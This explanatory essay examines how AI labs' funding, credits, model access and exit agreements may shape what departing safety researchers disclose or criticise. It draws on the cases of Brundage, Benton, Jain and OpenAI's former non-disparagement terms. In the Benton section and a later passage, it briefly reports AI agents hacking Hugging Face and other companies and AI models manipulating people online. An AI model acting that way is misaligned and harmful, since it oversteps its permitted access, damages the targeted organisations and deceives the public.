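# When AI labs fund the safety researchers who leave them: effects on disclosure and criticism

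## What sponsorship by a former employer is

AI safety researchers work on keeping AI systems from causing harm. Many of them work at AI labs, the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Some leave to work independently but still need a salary, computing power and access to the models they study, and sometimes their former lab offers to supply these. Sponsorship here means money, credits, model access or any other resource that a lab gives to a former employee's independent work. Few such offers are on the public record. The best documented is the one OpenAI made in October 2024 to Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do).

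The arrangement is delicate because many of these people leave to speak more freely. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that he could not publish on everything he thought important because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its staff's publications from so many angles. He considered some limits on publishing reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own policy, but for him the limits had "become too much". Fortune (2024) discussed his case alongside that of Helen Toner. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had berated Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

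Others have issued public warnings as they left. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned with a letter saying that the "world is in peril". According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week and criticized its advertising plans in a newspaper essay.

### The forms it takes

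A cash grant is the most useful form of sponsorship because it can pay for salaries and whatever else the work needs. Labs' public programmes for outsiders give an idea of the sums and conditions. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and provides a monthly stipend, computing resources and mentoring from OpenAI researchers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). OpenAI expects a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end, and fellows get no access to its internal systems. Anthropic announced a similar scheme for 10 to 15 fellows over six months. The Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million, gives larger sums, typically between £50,000 and £1 million per project. OpenAI committed about £5.6 million to the fund.

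A lab can withhold the next instalment of a grant or decline to renew it, but it cannot easily take back money it has already paid. The length of a grant therefore matters at least as much as its size. A researcher who has already received three years' salary has little to fear from the lab for most of that time, while a fellow on a five-month stipend has to think about the next source of income almost at once.

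API credits are prepaid use of a lab's models through its programming interface (the API), which lets a researcher's software send a model thousands of test questions and collect the answers. The public programmes offer small amounts. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* sets a maximum of $1,000, and Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) gives the same sum as the normal award. A senior researcher leaving a lab would presumably get more, but Brundage named no figure.

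Unlike a salary, OpenAI's credits expire after 12 months, and a researcher who wants more has to apply again. Researchers also cannot take them to a new institution. Only nonprofits and people with an active affiliation to a research organisation can apply, so someone who has just left a lab and has no institution does not qualify, which makes a personal offer worth more. But credits are the easiest form of sponsorship to replace, because anyone in a supported country can buy the same access at the list price.

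Account suspension is worse than expiry because it shuts out paying users too. Both labs hold sponsored researchers to their ordinary usage policies, which is a real difficulty for people whose work is to provoke models into misbehaving. Anthropic makes no exemption within its programme, but a researcher who already collaborates closely with one of its employees can ask that employee to start an internal approval process. Former colleagues are well placed to get an exemption this way if they are still on good terms, but probably not if they have just published a hostile essay.

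Early model access is permission to test a model before its public release, and researchers cannot buy it elsewhere. It lets a researcher find faults while the lab can still fix them, and publish on a new model while people are still deciding whether to trust it. It is also the form of sponsorship that a lab can most easily withdraw. Under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), written for safety researchers testing the forthcoming o3-mini and other models, OpenAI may stop access to any feature without prior notice. It may also review the researcher's prompts and the model's answers to enforce the terms, so it can see what a critic is testing before the critic publishes. The terms do not, however, require the researcher to give feedback. Anthropic excludes its non-public models from the credit programme and reserves them for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships".

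Paid consulting is a borderline case of sponsorship, because the lab buys work for itself and the fee supports the researcher's independent research only indirectly. The researcher also has regular contact with the lab's staff and usually takes on a new confidentiality duty (a promise not to reveal the company's non-public information). The lab can end the arrangement by not commissioning more work. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Expert AI Trainer at OpenAI* describes such an arrangement with Nathan Walker, an academic who had not been an OpenAI employee. He consulted for OpenAI between April 2024 and July 2025, and the university's conflict-of-interest office evaluated the role.

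Much of a lab's influence comes from choosing whom to support, before any support could be withdrawn. According to Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), developers act as gatekeepers and can favour research that fits their own priorities or threatens their business less. OpenAI and Anthropic are open about applying their own priorities in their credit programmes. OpenAI checks whether a proposal fits its research priorities, and Anthropic supports topics it considers high priority and may reject an application for any reason, without explanation.

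### Severance pay and equity

People leaving a lab may also receive severance pay, and many own equity (company shares or similar units), but neither is sponsorship. Severance is a payment for leaving, often in return for signing an exit agreement, and vested equity is pay that the employee has already earned. Sponsorship supports the work a person does after leaving, and the lab can usually decide every year or every few months whether to continue it.

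Sponsorship is easy to confuse with equity because equity can also make a critic cautious. Someone who holds shares in a lab loses money if public criticism lowers their value, whether or not the lab funds anything. This matters more as the companies move toward stock market listings. Anthropic was preparing for a major listing when Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). A researcher who leaves a lab and turns down sponsorship but keeps the shares still has a financial tie to it.

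### What a former safety employee knows

David Robinson, who left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, is a good example of a former employee with inside knowledge. In three and a half years there he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Someone in his position would know a good deal that outsiders can't see from the finished reports, such as how much time staff had for the tests, which worries were cut from the draft, and how managers responded to bad results. In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson wrote about the company's culture. His complaint, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, is that OpenAI takes a reactive approach and fixes problems only once they emerge. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.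 A reader with no access to the company can do little to judge between the two accounts except ask who has a reason to distort the truth.

Brundage, by contrast, had advised OpenAI's executives and board on what the company needed to do and where the gaps were, and that advice is not public.

The value of inside access can be overrated. In 2024, Brundage thought there was plenty of public information to justify urgency, and that what labs had internally was not far ahead of what anyone could use. But The News International reported that by October 2026 OpenAI had called off its latest model after tests found safety problems, so at least one system existed that outsiders could not examine. Inside knowledge also goes out of date faster in this field than in most, which is one reason a departing researcher might value early access so highly.

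A leaver's forecasts should be judged separately from a leaver's observations. Coxon had worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and not on safety. In his resignation post, quoted by The Brussels Times, he wrote that the people developing the technology sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The post is first-hand evidence of what his colleagues believed, but the prediction itself has no special standing, and nobody can test it now. The public response did not depend on this distinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of attention to AI risk in the days after his post, although calls for a slowdown from the heads of the labs added to it.

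Outsiders can check so little that they have to rely on how free the speaker seems to be to speak. They can evaluate a criticism only once someone has made it. When a sponsored researcher is silent on some point, outsiders can't tell whether the lab did well, the researcher knows nothing about it, or something held the researcher back.

### Why a lab offers and a researcher accepts

The reasons labs give in public are about research. OpenAI says it wants an outside field doing "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work", meaning work that does not share the lab's assumptions and so is less likely to fail where the lab's own work fails. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI says it hopes for fresh perspectives and new evaluations. Anthropic also mentions diversity of perspectives, but adds a somewhat different aim, faster progress "towards our AI safety priorities". Former employees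 suit either purpose because they already know the models and need no training.

Goodwill is a second, fairly visible motive. The terms of OpenAI's cybersecurity grant programme allow the company to use a recipient's name and project in its promotional material. The Next Web noted that OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. The timing is suggestive but weak evidence, because a five-month programme takes more than a few hours to design, even if OpenAI could have chosen when to announce it.

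A lab may also hope that its support will soften a former employee's criticism. No lab has said so, and the suspicion rests on incentives. Former safety employees are more believable than most critics, so the company benefits more from their restraint. But a lab that wanted to buy silence could do so more directly with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company even with true and public facts. When OpenAI offered to support Brundage, it assured him that it would not review his work before publication, which would be odd if it wanted to buy his silence. Even if a lab doesn't intend it, though, support can still soften a critic.

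Researchers accept sponsorship partly because they need the money. Mozilla notes that thorough outside research on these models can be expensive enough to keep people out of the field. Philanthropy, the obvious alternative, is also connected to the industry. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, depends on two stock-market listings. Sponsorship also keeps researchers close to the newest models. Brundage admitted that independence is "not trivial" to keep while staying near the state of the art. He said he wanted independence because policymakers often dismiss warnings from industry as hype, and because people are right to question policy ideas from those with a financial stake. A researcher in his position leaves partly to gain credibility, and loses some of it by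 accepting sponsorship.

### Legal promises, fear and gratitude

A sponsored researcher who learns something unflattering about the lab might not publish it because of a legal promise in their exit or funding agreement. A lawyer can read this written promise, a court can enforce it or strike it down, and the lab can release the researcher from it.

Another possible reason is fear of losing support. This fear can arise without a written condition or a threat, because it depends on what the researcher expects the lab to do, and the researcher may be wrong. A term that lets the lab end access without notice can add to this fear, even if the lab included it for ordinary security reasons.

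The remaining possibility is loyalty or gratitude, which can influence a researcher who has nothing to lose. An experiment by the economists Malmendier and Schmidt (2012), reported in *You Owe Me*, suggests that this influence is distinct from fear. Participants chose between two products, simple lotteries with known payoffs, on behalf of a "client", another participant. The chooser received the same wage whatever the decision. Before each choice, one of the two sellers could keep a token or pass it to the chooser, for whom it doubled in value. Everyone was anonymous, the groups changed after every round, and the seller never learned what the chooser had picked, so the chooser could gain nothing by favouring that seller. The experiment had 740 undergraduate participants, according to the American Economic Association's *You owe me* (2017), a summary of the published version.

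The tokens still influenced choices. When one product was plainly worse for the client, fewer than 10 percent of choosers picked it in rounds without gifts, but almost 50 percent did after a gift from its seller, even though they understood why the seller had given it. When choosers were buying for themselves and a bad choice would have cost them their own money, the gift had less effect, and it had none when the product was much worse. This is a concern for sponsorship because the public, like the client, is harmed when a criticism is missing.

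When the seller of the better product could have given a token as a gift but kept it, the product's share of choices fell from over 90 percent to under 60. If people leaving labs behave at all like this, a leaver whom the lab chose not to support may be harsher than the facts warrant, so an unsponsored critic is not necessarily neutral.

It is hard to say how closely students with tokens resemble a safety researcher with a grant. The researcher cares about the subject and has a public reputation for candour to protect, which should make a favour less influential. But they also have years of friendship with the people they would be criticising. Brundage described himself as "incredibly grateful" for his time at OpenAI in the same post in which he reported the offer, so he was grateful before receiving any support and would have remained so if he had declined it.

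The three constraints also have different remedies. A lab that waives its non-disparagement clause removes the legal promise but not the fear or the gratitude. Paying for several years in advance reduces the fear. Such a large grant may also reduce the gratitude. Malmendier and Schmidt found that choosers favoured the giver in 68 percent of cases, but in only 50 percent when the gift was three times as large. They attribute this to people expecting the larger gift and so feeling less obliged by it.

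## Which departing researchers were offered sponsorship, and how others were funded

### OpenAI's offer to Miles Brundage

Brundage announced his departure in October 2024, after more than six years at OpenAI. He had started as a research scientist on the policy team, later ran policy research, and then became the senior adviser on AGI readiness. He left partly because of the limits on publishing, but he also wanted to be less biased. He found it hard to be impartial about an organisation while working with its people every day, and he was sure that some bias had got into his own analysis. He also felt he had done much of what he could from inside, and he thought he could do more from outside about the rest of the world's readiness, which included regulating OpenAI. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

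Brundage mentioned the offer near the end of the post, while discussing how he would stay independent. OpenAI had offered his "new effort" funding, API credits and early model access. It had also assured him that the support would not involve pre-publication review, which is a sponsor's right to see, delay or change work before it appears. He did not give amounts, dates or other terms.

He had not yet decided whether to found a nonprofit or join an existing one. He was looking for co-founders and had never started a nonprofit before. Money probably helps an organisation most at this stage, when it has no other donors and can't hire anyone. A sponsor may also have the most influence then, because the founders are still deciding what to work on.

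Brundage appreciated OpenAI's promise not to review his work, but wrote that he had not made a final decision about the support because it "may compromise the reality and/or perception of independence". Sponsorship compromises the reality of independence if the researcher drops a topic or softens a conclusion, and the perception if readers discount a conclusion that the researcher reached honestly. The promise removed one way for OpenAI to control his work, but readers who knew that OpenAI was paying could still have doubted the results. He planned to decide with his future colleagues, weighing the harm to independence against the extra work that the support would make possible.

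The rest of the post was mild. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, noted that it contained no overt swipes at the company and that Altman was among those who had commented on earlier versions. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, but added that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial. He called corner-cutting on safety an industry-wide problem and said he did not mean OpenAI in particular. He still recommended working at OpenAI to most people who had the chance. The company's spokesperson told Meyer that it was "excited to learn from his work".

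The offer may not explain the post's mild tone, which has several other possible explanations. Brundage was still an employee when he published the post, and he hoped to release one more paper with OpenAI. He believed that careful people inside a lab improve its culture, so he had a reason not to scare them away with a bitter farewell. Perhaps he had few complaints. He also disclosed the offer and his doubts about it, though nobody had required him to.

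### What became of the offer

Brundage co-founded a nonprofit in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026 as the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The think tank advocates having outside auditors check the leading AI companies' safety and security claims, much as accountants check a company's books. It does not plan to become a large auditing firm.

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage listed the institute's donors, which include Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, Fathom, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the AI Underwriting Company, and two individuals, Geoff Ralston and Craig Falls. Several current and former non-executive employees of AI companies also donated. No donor supplied more than half of the funding. OpenAI is not on the list, so AVERI seems not to have taken its cash, but Brundage did not mention the 2024 offer in the post or say what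 he had decided about it.

It is less clear whether AVERI accepted API credits from OpenAI. In the launch post, Brundage wrote that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered it credits, but not whether it had accepted them. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), which summarises an interview he gave later that month, reports that AVERI had received credits from six AI developers for testing and avoided taking cash from them. The summary is rough (it spells METR, an evaluation organisation, as "METER") and does not name the six. If it is right, OpenAI is very probably among them. None of these accounts covers early model access, so outsiders can't tell what happened to that part of the offer.

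Even if AVERI uses OpenAI's credits, the arrangement has changed since 2024, when OpenAI made a personal offer to a researcher who was about to leave. OpenAI is now one of several competing companies that have offered credits to the institute. If OpenAI stopped its credits, AVERI could buy access to the same models and would still have whatever the other companies gave.

But AVERI needs the labs' cooperation, which it can't get from anyone else. It is planning pilot audits with companies, and its idea of an audit depends on "deep, secure access to non-public information". A lab that disliked something Brundage had written could decline to take part in a pilot. A list of donors wouldn't show this dependence, and an institute that took no credits would still have it.

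AVERI also has to keep raising money, and the donors it must persuade to give again are mostly philanthropists and investors. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of operations. At that rate of spending, $7.5 million would last about 14 months, though it would last longer with the launch team of seven, including Brundage.

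The gifts from lab employees are harder to classify. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability. Their gifts are not lab sponsorship, because the company did not choose the recipient and does not control whether its staff give again. But a current employee's spare money probably comes from the lab's salary and shares, so a donor may want more oversight but not a scandal that lowers the share price. The absence of executives among the donors helps, because outsiders would struggle to tell a chief executive's personal gift from the company's. Brundage did not say how many employees had given or how much, so it is hard to know whether any of this matters.

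One of the corporate donors, the AI Underwriting Company, also has a conflict of interest. It insures AI risks and writes standards for AI companies, and audits would let it check whether those companies comply. It stands to gain if AVERI's campaign succeeds, but this gives it a reason to want more scrutiny of the labs.

Brundage has kept criticising the industry. He told Kahn he had learned at OpenAI that nobody forces companies to work with outside experts on safety, and that "they kind of write their own rules". In the launch post, he called it "totally insane" for AI to get less scrutiny than ordinary technologies if it is more dangerous. Both remarks are sharper than anything in his farewell post, though he aimed them at AI companies in general. Some readers have found his other blog posts since leaving much harsher about OpenAI itself.

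The best-documented offer, made to Brundage, did not silence him, but he seems to have turned down the money, which was the part most likely to make him cautious. We therefore can't tell from his case how he would have written if OpenAI had been paying his staff.

### Joe Benton's move to METR

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to take a job at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. He had meant to explain why later, but Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made him want to say more right away. He published his reasons in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) two weeks after leaving, before he started the new job.

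Benton was much blunter than Brundage had been. He argued that competition pushes every leading company to put too little effort into safety, and that humanity could permanently lose control to AI systems built in the next few years. His former employer, Anthropic, had not had an incident as severe as the one in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but he attributed this partly to luck. He also pointed out that Anthropic's models had manipulated people on the internet.

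Benton was kinder about the staff. He wrote that many safety researchers he knew wanted to do right by the world but felt stuck, because if their company stopped, less careful people would take its place, and if it carried on, the researchers might be taking part in enormous harm.

The post contains a lot of criticism but little disclosure. Benton linked to published accounts of the incidents he mentioned, including one from Anthropic. The inside information he added was mostly about the mood among his colleagues, many of whom he described as terrified of the systems they were building. He named his former manager, Evan Hubinger, who had already said publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 percent. A confidentiality duty might explain why the post contains so little new information. But Benton may have had no secret that he thought the public needed, or he may have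 wanted to make a general argument. His main complaint was that outsiders can't see what happens at the frontier, and he called for companies to report safety incidents and near-misses and to submit to independent assessments.

His new salary will come from METR. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes stated that METR had not accepted payment from the leading labs for running evaluations. She also described how expensive independence is. METR has to follow the newest safety research closely, so it must compete with the labs for staff. A researcher who joins METR has colleagues who do similar work and a salary funded by sources other than the labs, and so doesn't need a grant from the old lab.

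Anthropic may still affect Benton's work. METR's work includes assessing the arguments that labs make for the safety of their models, and Barnes noted that these arguments increasingly depend on details of how a model was trained. The labs hold much of that information. Anthropic can't stop Benton's pay, but it could share less with METR. There is no evidence that it has done so or would do so over an employee's blog post. As an established evaluator, METR also has some protection that a lone researcher lacks, since outsiders would probably notice if it stopped assessing one of the largest labs and would ask why.

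Benton did not mention in the post whether he still owns Anthropic shares or what he signed when he left. Readers therefore know who will employ him but not whether he still has a financial tie to Anthropic. If he does own shares, they did not stop him from criticising the company.

### Rishub Jain and Sampura Research

Rishub Jain took a philanthropic grant. He joined the safety team at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, in 2023 and worked on combining human and AI judgement to catch bad behaviour by AI systems. In 2024 he and his colleagues published a paper in which the combination found more vulnerabilities than AI alone. According to a syndicated story carried by NDTV Profit, the advantage was modest and some of the team were discouraged. Jain thought he had only begun to explore the idea. He left the team and continued the work in his own time, paying for some of the computing power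 himself.

He left DeepMind altogether in May 2026 and founded a nonprofit, Sampura Research, with Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee. They are building a "judge", a system in which an AI checks other AI models and might ask a person when it is unsure. They also plan a public leaderboard comparing their judge with human reviewers and with judges built only on models such as OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini.

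The founders have raised $6.5 million and have pledges of another $4.2 million. NDTV Profit names only one donor, Coefficient Giving, whose grant covers the next 18 months. It doesn't report the size of that grant or the source of any remaining money, so readers can't tell from its story whether Google or anyone at Google contributed.

Jain had asked for much less. He had considered doing independent research and mentoring younger scientists, and he applied to Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover research expenses. Jake Mendel, a programme officer there, told the reporter that the funder had encouraged Jain to come back with a more ambitious proposal. Jain now expects to have more resources for this work than he had at Google. A researcher with his record therefore has ways to pay for independent work other than a lab's support. But the news is much less likely to cover researchers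 who left a lab, failed to raise money and went back to industry.

Sampura will have ordinary dealings with the labs even if it takes no funding from them. It needs access to GPT and Gemini to test judges built on those models, and it can buy that access. It also wants companies to use its system, so the labs are both subjects and possible users of its work. A company can ignore a product because it dislikes the maker, but this gives it less influence over the maker than a grant would.

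While he worked at DeepMind, Jain took part in a union drive and joined colleagues in warning about military uses of AI. Surprisingly, he talks mostly about research in the NDTV Profit story, even though by then he had his own organisation and no reported money from Google. Jacob said the nonprofit is less concerned with specific harms than with overseeing much more capable models in the future. Jain may have campaigned at DeepMind because he could change something there as an employee, and then turned to research he had wanted to do for years, so it would be a mistake to call this self-censorship. If he had taken money from Google, though, outsiders might well have blamed the money for the change.

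Coefficient Giving also donates to AVERI, so two of these three researchers rely partly on the same philanthropic funder, which is waiting for money from AI companies' stock-market listings. Whether this makes anyone more careful about what they write is guesswork. The connection is looser than with a lab's own grant, because Coefficient Giving chooses its own grantees and a lab can't cancel the grant. But avoiding a former employer's money does not make a researcher's income fully independent of the AI industry.

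### Why so little is on the record

Accounts of other departures tend not to say how the researcher was funded afterwards. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in 2026 after objecting to its defence agreements, and accused Google in a public post of breaking its own ethical commitments. NDTV Profit reports his criticism but not how he will support himself. In July 2026 Joshua Achiam, who had taken over some of Brundage's projects, announced that he would leave OpenAI after nearly nine years. *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI had dissolved Achiam's team that February and moved him to a role with no power to review new products before launch. Achiam gave no specific reason for leaving, and the article names no next employer.

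None of these accounts identifies anyone besides Brundage to whom a lab offered support, or describes a lab withdrawing support from a former employee who criticised it. This is only weak evidence that such offers and withdrawals are rare, because the accounts cover a handful of people and most of the relevant facts would be private.

An offer becomes public only if someone chooses to reveal it. Brundage disclosed OpenAI's in a short passage near the end of a long post. Without that passage, readers of AVERI's donor list would have had no reason to suspect that OpenAI had offered him money. A researcher who turns down an offer has little to gain by mentioning it, and one who accepts may not want the questions. American charities can generally leave donors' names out of their published accounts, and individual researchers with no organisation publish no accounts. The known cases probably over-represent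 people like Brundage, who worry about independence and write about it openly.

It would be even harder to see a lab withdraw support to punish criticism, because it could let credits expire or choose a different applicant next time without saying why. Budgets and research priorities also change, so neither outsiders nor the researcher might know whether a critical essay caused a refusal. A researcher who hopes to get the support back also has a reason not to complain in public.

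Self-censorship may leave no record. A researcher who decides not to write a paragraph has no rejected draft to show, and may sincerely believe the paragraph was not important enough to include. Proof would usually have to come from the researcher, as a later admission or as earlier drafts that were more critical.

More cases would help show whether offers soften criticism, but only if they were reasonably alike. Benton, who had no known offer from his old lab, wrote a harsher post than Brundage's farewell, but other differences between them could explain that. The two men left different companies nearly two years apart. Benton had already gone when he wrote, while Brundage still had a few days left at OpenAI. By September 2026, AI agents had broken into other companies' systems and Coxon had just resigned in public, so Benton had more to be alarmed about and a more attentive audience.

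The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's charitable arm, plans to support independent testing and evaluation of AI models, and has put OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba in charge of the work. If a former OpenAI researcher received one of its grants, the money would not come directly from the company, but one of the company's founders would be running the programme.

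## What exit agreements and whistleblower laws let a former employee say

Employees of AI labs promise to keep the company's secrets when they join, may sign an exit agreement when they leave, and often own shares for years afterwards. Any of these can limit what they say, whether or not the lab later gives them a grant. The best-known example is OpenAI's exit agreement, which until May 2024 barred departing employees from ever criticising the company.

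### OpenAI's exit agreement before May 2024

Departing employees were under pressure to sign because of how OpenAI paid them. Many earned more in equity than in salary. This equity came as profit participation units, which were tied to the company's profits and could be sold only at tender offers that OpenAI occasionally organised. *OpenAI: Exodus* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reproduces the clause from the papers that employees signed on joining. Anyone who left had to sign a "general release of claims" within 60 days, or OpenAI would cancel their units, including the vested ones.

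A general release is normally a promise not to sue over anything that has happened so far, so a new employee could have read the clause carefully and still not expected a ban on criticism. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) reports that the document leavers received also contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed would break it. The clause covered criticism based on public information, so someone who told a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper was weak might have violated it. In return, leavers got only the equity they had already earned.

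The secrecy misled outsiders too. When Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on controlling future AI systems, left in May 2024, he announced only "I resigned". People speculated for days about what he had seen. He then wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Outsiders could not tell whether he had refused to sign the exit agreement, had not signed it yet, or had signed it and decided to risk breaking it.

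In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI also gave departing employees only seven days to sign their exit documents, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". The other asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him he could not take part in future tender offers. Being excluded was nearly as bad as losing the units, because he had no other way to sell them. It also let OpenAI say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The founding documents of the company that handled the equity gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell at a tender offer, and let it reduce a dismissed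 employee's vested holdings to zero.

A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". A court might well have refused to enforce some of these terms, but a departing employee would have had to risk most of their savings to find out, and hardly anyone did.

### How the terms became public

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, and estimated that the equity he was giving up was about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

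He did this to keep the right to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he wanted to say. He could not reveal OpenAI's secrets, because he was still bound by the confidentiality duty he had accepted on joining. He kept a freedom most people assume they have anyway, to state his opinions and discuss public facts.

Because he had not signed, he could also talk about the agreement. Mowshowitz believed that everyone who left before him had signed. If so, OpenAI's later assurance that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity is less reassuring, because the company had not needed to cancel any.

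Piper's report appeared on 17 May 2024. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and never would, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. He invited former employees who were worried about an old agreement to contact him. That meant asking the chief executive for permission to criticise his company, which is unappealing, and several former employees told Piper they wanted an unconditional release.

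Vox published a second report on 22 May with documents that made Altman's account harder to believe. His signature, dated 10 April 2023, was on the founding documents that contained the clauses. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision went back to 2019 and that the company had noticed the problem about a month earlier. Kwon had signed a letter telling departing employees that they had to sign the release within 60 days to keep their units. None of this proves that Altman knew about the clauses, since executives sometimes sign long documents without reading all of them.

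On 23 May OpenAI sent former employees a memo, which CNBC saw. According to CNBC, OpenAI promised not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, and not to enforce the non-disparagement terms or the non-solicitation terms (which typically stop leavers from recruiting former colleagues). It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. By OpenAI's account, Kokotajlo had therefore kept his units, although he could not have known this when he refused to sign.

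The release did not cover "mutual" clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the former employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI did not say how many people the exception covered. Departing employees usually have to negotiate for a mutual promise, so the exception probably applied mostly to senior people, who are also likely to know the most.

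OpenAI kept two other restraints on former employees, their duty of confidentiality and its own discretion over tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell their shares at the same price as everyone else, regardless of where they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. Vox argued that OpenAI should commit to never excluding anyone from a sale for criticising the company.

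### The Right to Warn letter and Anthropic's severance agreements

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the memo, thirteen current and former AI lab employees published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them, including Kokotajlo, had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and six of the thirteen signed anonymously.

They asked the labs for four commitments. The first was to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to stop retaliating against critics by interfering with any "vested economic benefit". The second was to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. The third was to support a culture in which current and former employees could raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets. The fourth was not to retaliate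 against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The last request was the most contentious. Labs have good reasons to guard the details of their models, and employees can misjudge whether other ways of raising a concern have failed. To address this, the signatories accepted that employees should first use an anonymous process once an adequate one existed. Until then, they argued, employees should be free to take their concerns to the public.

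Their argument about the law also matters for sponsorship. They considered ordinary whistleblower protection inadequate because it focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved no lawbreaking. A lab could also honour the first commitment and still stop funding a sponsored researcher who criticised it, because a future grant is not a vested benefit.

Anthropic's own clauses became public in July 2024, after a participant on the forum LessWrong accused the company of using secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in the same discussion that the company had never connected such agreements to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement clauses by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had begun removing the clauses from its standard agreements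 on 1 June. He added that it would not enforce the old ones against people who wanted to raise safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

Anthropic's practice was milder than OpenAI's, because employees who refused severance when they left still kept everything they had earned. Those who resigned without severance presumably had nothing to sign. But the agreements could be just as secret. McCandlish conceded that some were unclear about whether people could disclose them, and one former employee replied that his had plainly forbidden it. The promise not to enforce the agreements also covered only safety concerns, so it might not protect complaints about pay, politics or the treatment of staff.

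### The labs' terms in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to publish their current exit agreements, so outsiders have to rely on what the companies promised in 2024 and how former employees have behaved since. Both companies promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from their standard agreements, but those promises don't prevent either one from negotiating such a clause with a particular person, for example as part of a large severance payment or to settle a dispute.

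What former employees have said publicly suggests that OpenAI has kept its promise. Andrew Ho, a researcher, left in July 2026 after eight months. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by 5 a.m. the next day he had publicly told his former colleagues that the frontier labs were overvalued and urged them to sell shares while they could. David Robinson criticised OpenAI's safety culture in a national magazine that autumn. Under the old agreement, both would have risked their vested equity.

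Former employees who speak publicly are a poor sample of everyone who has left OpenAI. Anyone who has signed a non-disparagement clause since 2024 is likely to be quiet, and if the clause is secret, nobody will count them. The record can therefore show only that some former employees are free to criticise the company.

Former employees who speak publicly are still bound by confidentiality. They can usually say that the company's testing is too rushed, but they may break their agreement if they support this by describing a particular test that managers cut short. It is often hard to separate an opinion from the confidential facts behind it, so a cautious person without a lawyer will probably say less than they are allowed to.

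### How shares can restrain a critic without a clause

For most critics, the fear of lowering the value of their own shares is a weaker incentive to stay quiet than it looks. Ho had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares. To cost him 1 percent of that, or $7,000, his criticism would have had to lower the value of the whole company by 1 percent, which a blog post rarely does. At the $852 billion valuation OpenAI used in August 2026, 1 percent is about $8.5 billion.

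A shareholder has a stronger incentive to stay quiet about a problem serious enough to delay a stock market listing or start a government investigation. The public most needs to hear about such problems, but revealing one could cost the shareholder a large part of their savings. Ho thought OpenAI's value might plausibly fall by half after a listing, which would cost him about $350,000. He described the shares as a "huge proportion" of his net worth and admitted he was stressed about them.

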